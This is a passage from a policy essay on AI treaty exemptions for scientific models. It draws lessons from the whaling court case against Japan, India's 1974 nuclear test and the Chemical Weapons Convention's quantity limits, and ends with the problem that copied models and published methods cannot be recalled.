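The minke target was about twice that of the first programme's last years, though the two programmes had much the same aims. When catches fell far below the target, Japan kept it but maintained that the smaller catches could still give meaningful results. To the court, this suggested that the target was larger than the research needed. By Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback targets were too small to answer its questions. The court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods. JARPA II had killed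 about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither about the programme's aims.

The judges accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research. They still ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits were not "for purposes of" research, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

A regulator could apply the same test to AI by asking whether the science explains a model's design. This is more useful than asking whether the project is scientific, since almost any model that chemists use has some scientific use. In the earlier example of a company that adds text to its protein model, the regulator could ask why protein research needs 8 trillion tokens of web pages and code, and whether the company had tried a narrower model. A few years later, it could check whether the company had produced protein research with the model or had mostly used it to answer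 customers' emails.

Japan couldn't show that its research needed so many whales, but a laboratory may well be able to show that its research needs a general model. Intern-S1-Pro's developers, for example, could point to its lead over a specialised biology model. The whaling test should therefore work fairly well against companies that relabel a general model as a scientific one, but it would do little about drift, in which every extension has a scientific reason.

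A company could also choose aims so vague that they justify anything. The court counted JARPA II's lack of an end date against it and thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. An AI exemption could require both a time frame and intermediate targets.

The test also came only after Japan had been whaling under research permits in the Antarctic for more than 25 years and its two programmes had killed over 10,000 minke whales. Australia could sue only because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. Payne (2014) notes in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling didn't affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific and left Japan free to plan new hunts that met the convention's requirements.

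Japan did plan a new research programme, and its whalers returned to the Antarctic under it in the 2015–16 season, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. The judgment had cut the target by more than half, but it couldn't restrain a country that was willing to leave the convention. Japan left in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion

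Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which India agreed in 1956 to use only for research and other peaceful purposes. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS's spent fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), which describes the reactor's safeguards as lax.

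The two governments had already disagreed about what counted as "peaceful". In 1970, the United States told India that it would not accept any nuclear explosive as a peaceful use, whatever its purpose. Firstpost, drawing on declassified documents, reports that India denied that it intended to develop nuclear weapons but claimed wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

On the day of India's 1974 nuclear test, Schneider (1974) reviewed Indian officials' public statements in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable. Officials had said they were studying such explosions, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had mentioned the ecological and geological aspects. Schneider concludes, "We find no dissimulation here." But an assessment from later that month, held by the National Security Archive (1974), judged that India's military almost certainly wanted to keep the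 option of using the devices as weapons.

This is closer to definitional drift than to relabelling, because India openly read an undefined word more broadly than its supplier did. The American objection didn't stop the test. The word "scientific" could cause the same trouble in an AI treaty, since one government might think it covers research on better training methods and another might not.

Exporters responded by tightening controls on their sales. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their 1975 guidelines called for restraint in exporting sensitive technology, such as the means of extracting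 plutonium from spent fuel, and listed items that a country could buy only under international safeguards.

A separate committee of exporters sets three conditions for selling the items on its list, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The buyer must promise not to use them in explosives, accept the agency's safeguards, and impose the same conditions if it resells them. The promise about explosives fixes the weakness in the 1956 agreement, because nobody has to decide whether an explosion is peaceful.

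These controls have a mixed record. The suppliers' guidelines are voluntary, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. George Vest, an American official who helped found the group, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes but couldn't prevent a country from developing weapons by itself. The group later granted India an exception to its rules. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it still refuses to admit India as a member because India hasn't joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

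Specialised chips are the obvious AI counterpart of heavy water. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips through the supply chain and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Officials could do both without deciding what counts as science.

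But they would have to settle it eventually, because the same chips can train a weather model or a chatbot. The nuclear exporters' solution was to forbid a specific use, explosives, instead of relying on the word "peaceful". Millidge's ban on training models for AI research also forbids a specific use, though such training is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion.

### Toxic chemicals in permitted quantities

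The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most carefully drafted exemption of the three. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include research, medicine, industry and farming. A laboratory can't keep a tonne of nerve agent by calling it medical research, because no medical research needs that much.

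The treaty adds fixed limits for the most dangerous chemicals, known as Schedule 1. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the main ones:

- A country may have no more than 1 tonne in total.
- It may produce them at one small facility, which it must declare and open to inspection.
- Other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year, also under inspection.
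- A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare it.

Facilities that must declare their production tell the OPCW each year what they made and what they plan to make next. Inspectors at the 10 kg facilities check that the amounts are correctly declared and "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", and that nobody is diverting the chemicals to other uses. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organisation carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, 11 of them at Schedule 1 facilities. It plans 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned that costs and poor security might prevent some of them.

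The definition also covers chemicals that nobody developed as weapons, including those made for medical research. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died with the frog toxin epibatidine in his body and that it had poisoned him. Chemists have made epibatidine since the 1990s and hoped it would lead to new painkillers, but it was too toxic. The Director-General replied to the announcement that using any toxic chemical to kill people makes it a chemical weapon, regardless of where it came from.

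Rules based on purpose are still hard to enforce when the same substance has both permitted and forbidden uses. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW found tear gas in several samples from battlefields in Ukraine. Inspecting the stocks beforehand couldn't have shown how anyone would use them. A model that can both plan chemistry experiments and write advertising poses the same problem.

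Inspection also depends on what a government reveals. The OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations since 2014, and 19 remain unresolved. In January 2026, its inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders left from the former government's programme, but they were gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Syria's former government hid its weapons rather than passing them off as research, so the case shows a weakness in inspection more than in the exemption.

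MIRI's draft resembles the chemical rules, since its requirements also get stricter as the quantity rises. A drafter could bring it closer to those rules by requiring developers to declare a purpose and then checking the type of data as well as the amount of compute. A company that declared a protein model but trained it on trillions of tokens of web text would then have to explain the mismatch.

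The analogy is weaker for quantity. More nerve agent can kill more people, but more compute doesn't necessarily make a model broader, as the comparison of Evo 2 with Qwen3-14B showed. The type of data is a better guide to breadth for a pure protein or DNA model. It is much less helpful for a model that has to read scientific papers, because the declared purpose itself requires text.

### Copies and published methods

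Whales, plutonium and nerve agents are physical things that inspectors can count, and a country that wants more has to catch or make more. For example, Japan is destroying chemical weapons that it abandoned in China. By the end of January 2026, it had reported destroying 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, and the OPCW had verified this. Nobody could produce a similar count for an AI model that has been freely available to download, because everyone who downloaded it can make as many copies as they like.

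An AI exemption is harder to withdraw than a whaling permit. Japan's whalers needed a new permit every year, so revoking the permits stopped the hunt. If a regulator discovered that an exempt model had become general, it could order the developer to stop using it, but copies on other people's computers would keep working. This makes a check before release much more valuable than a court case afterwards. Even that check could be too late if someone steals the model during development.

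Methods spread even more easily. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could restrict technology because reactors and reprocessing plants are hard to build without outside help, and a country that had the plans still needed the materials. Once DeepSeek had published the GRPO method, other laboratories could use it without buying anything from DeepSeek. A government that controlled chips could limit how much those laboratories gained from it, but couldn't make it secret again.
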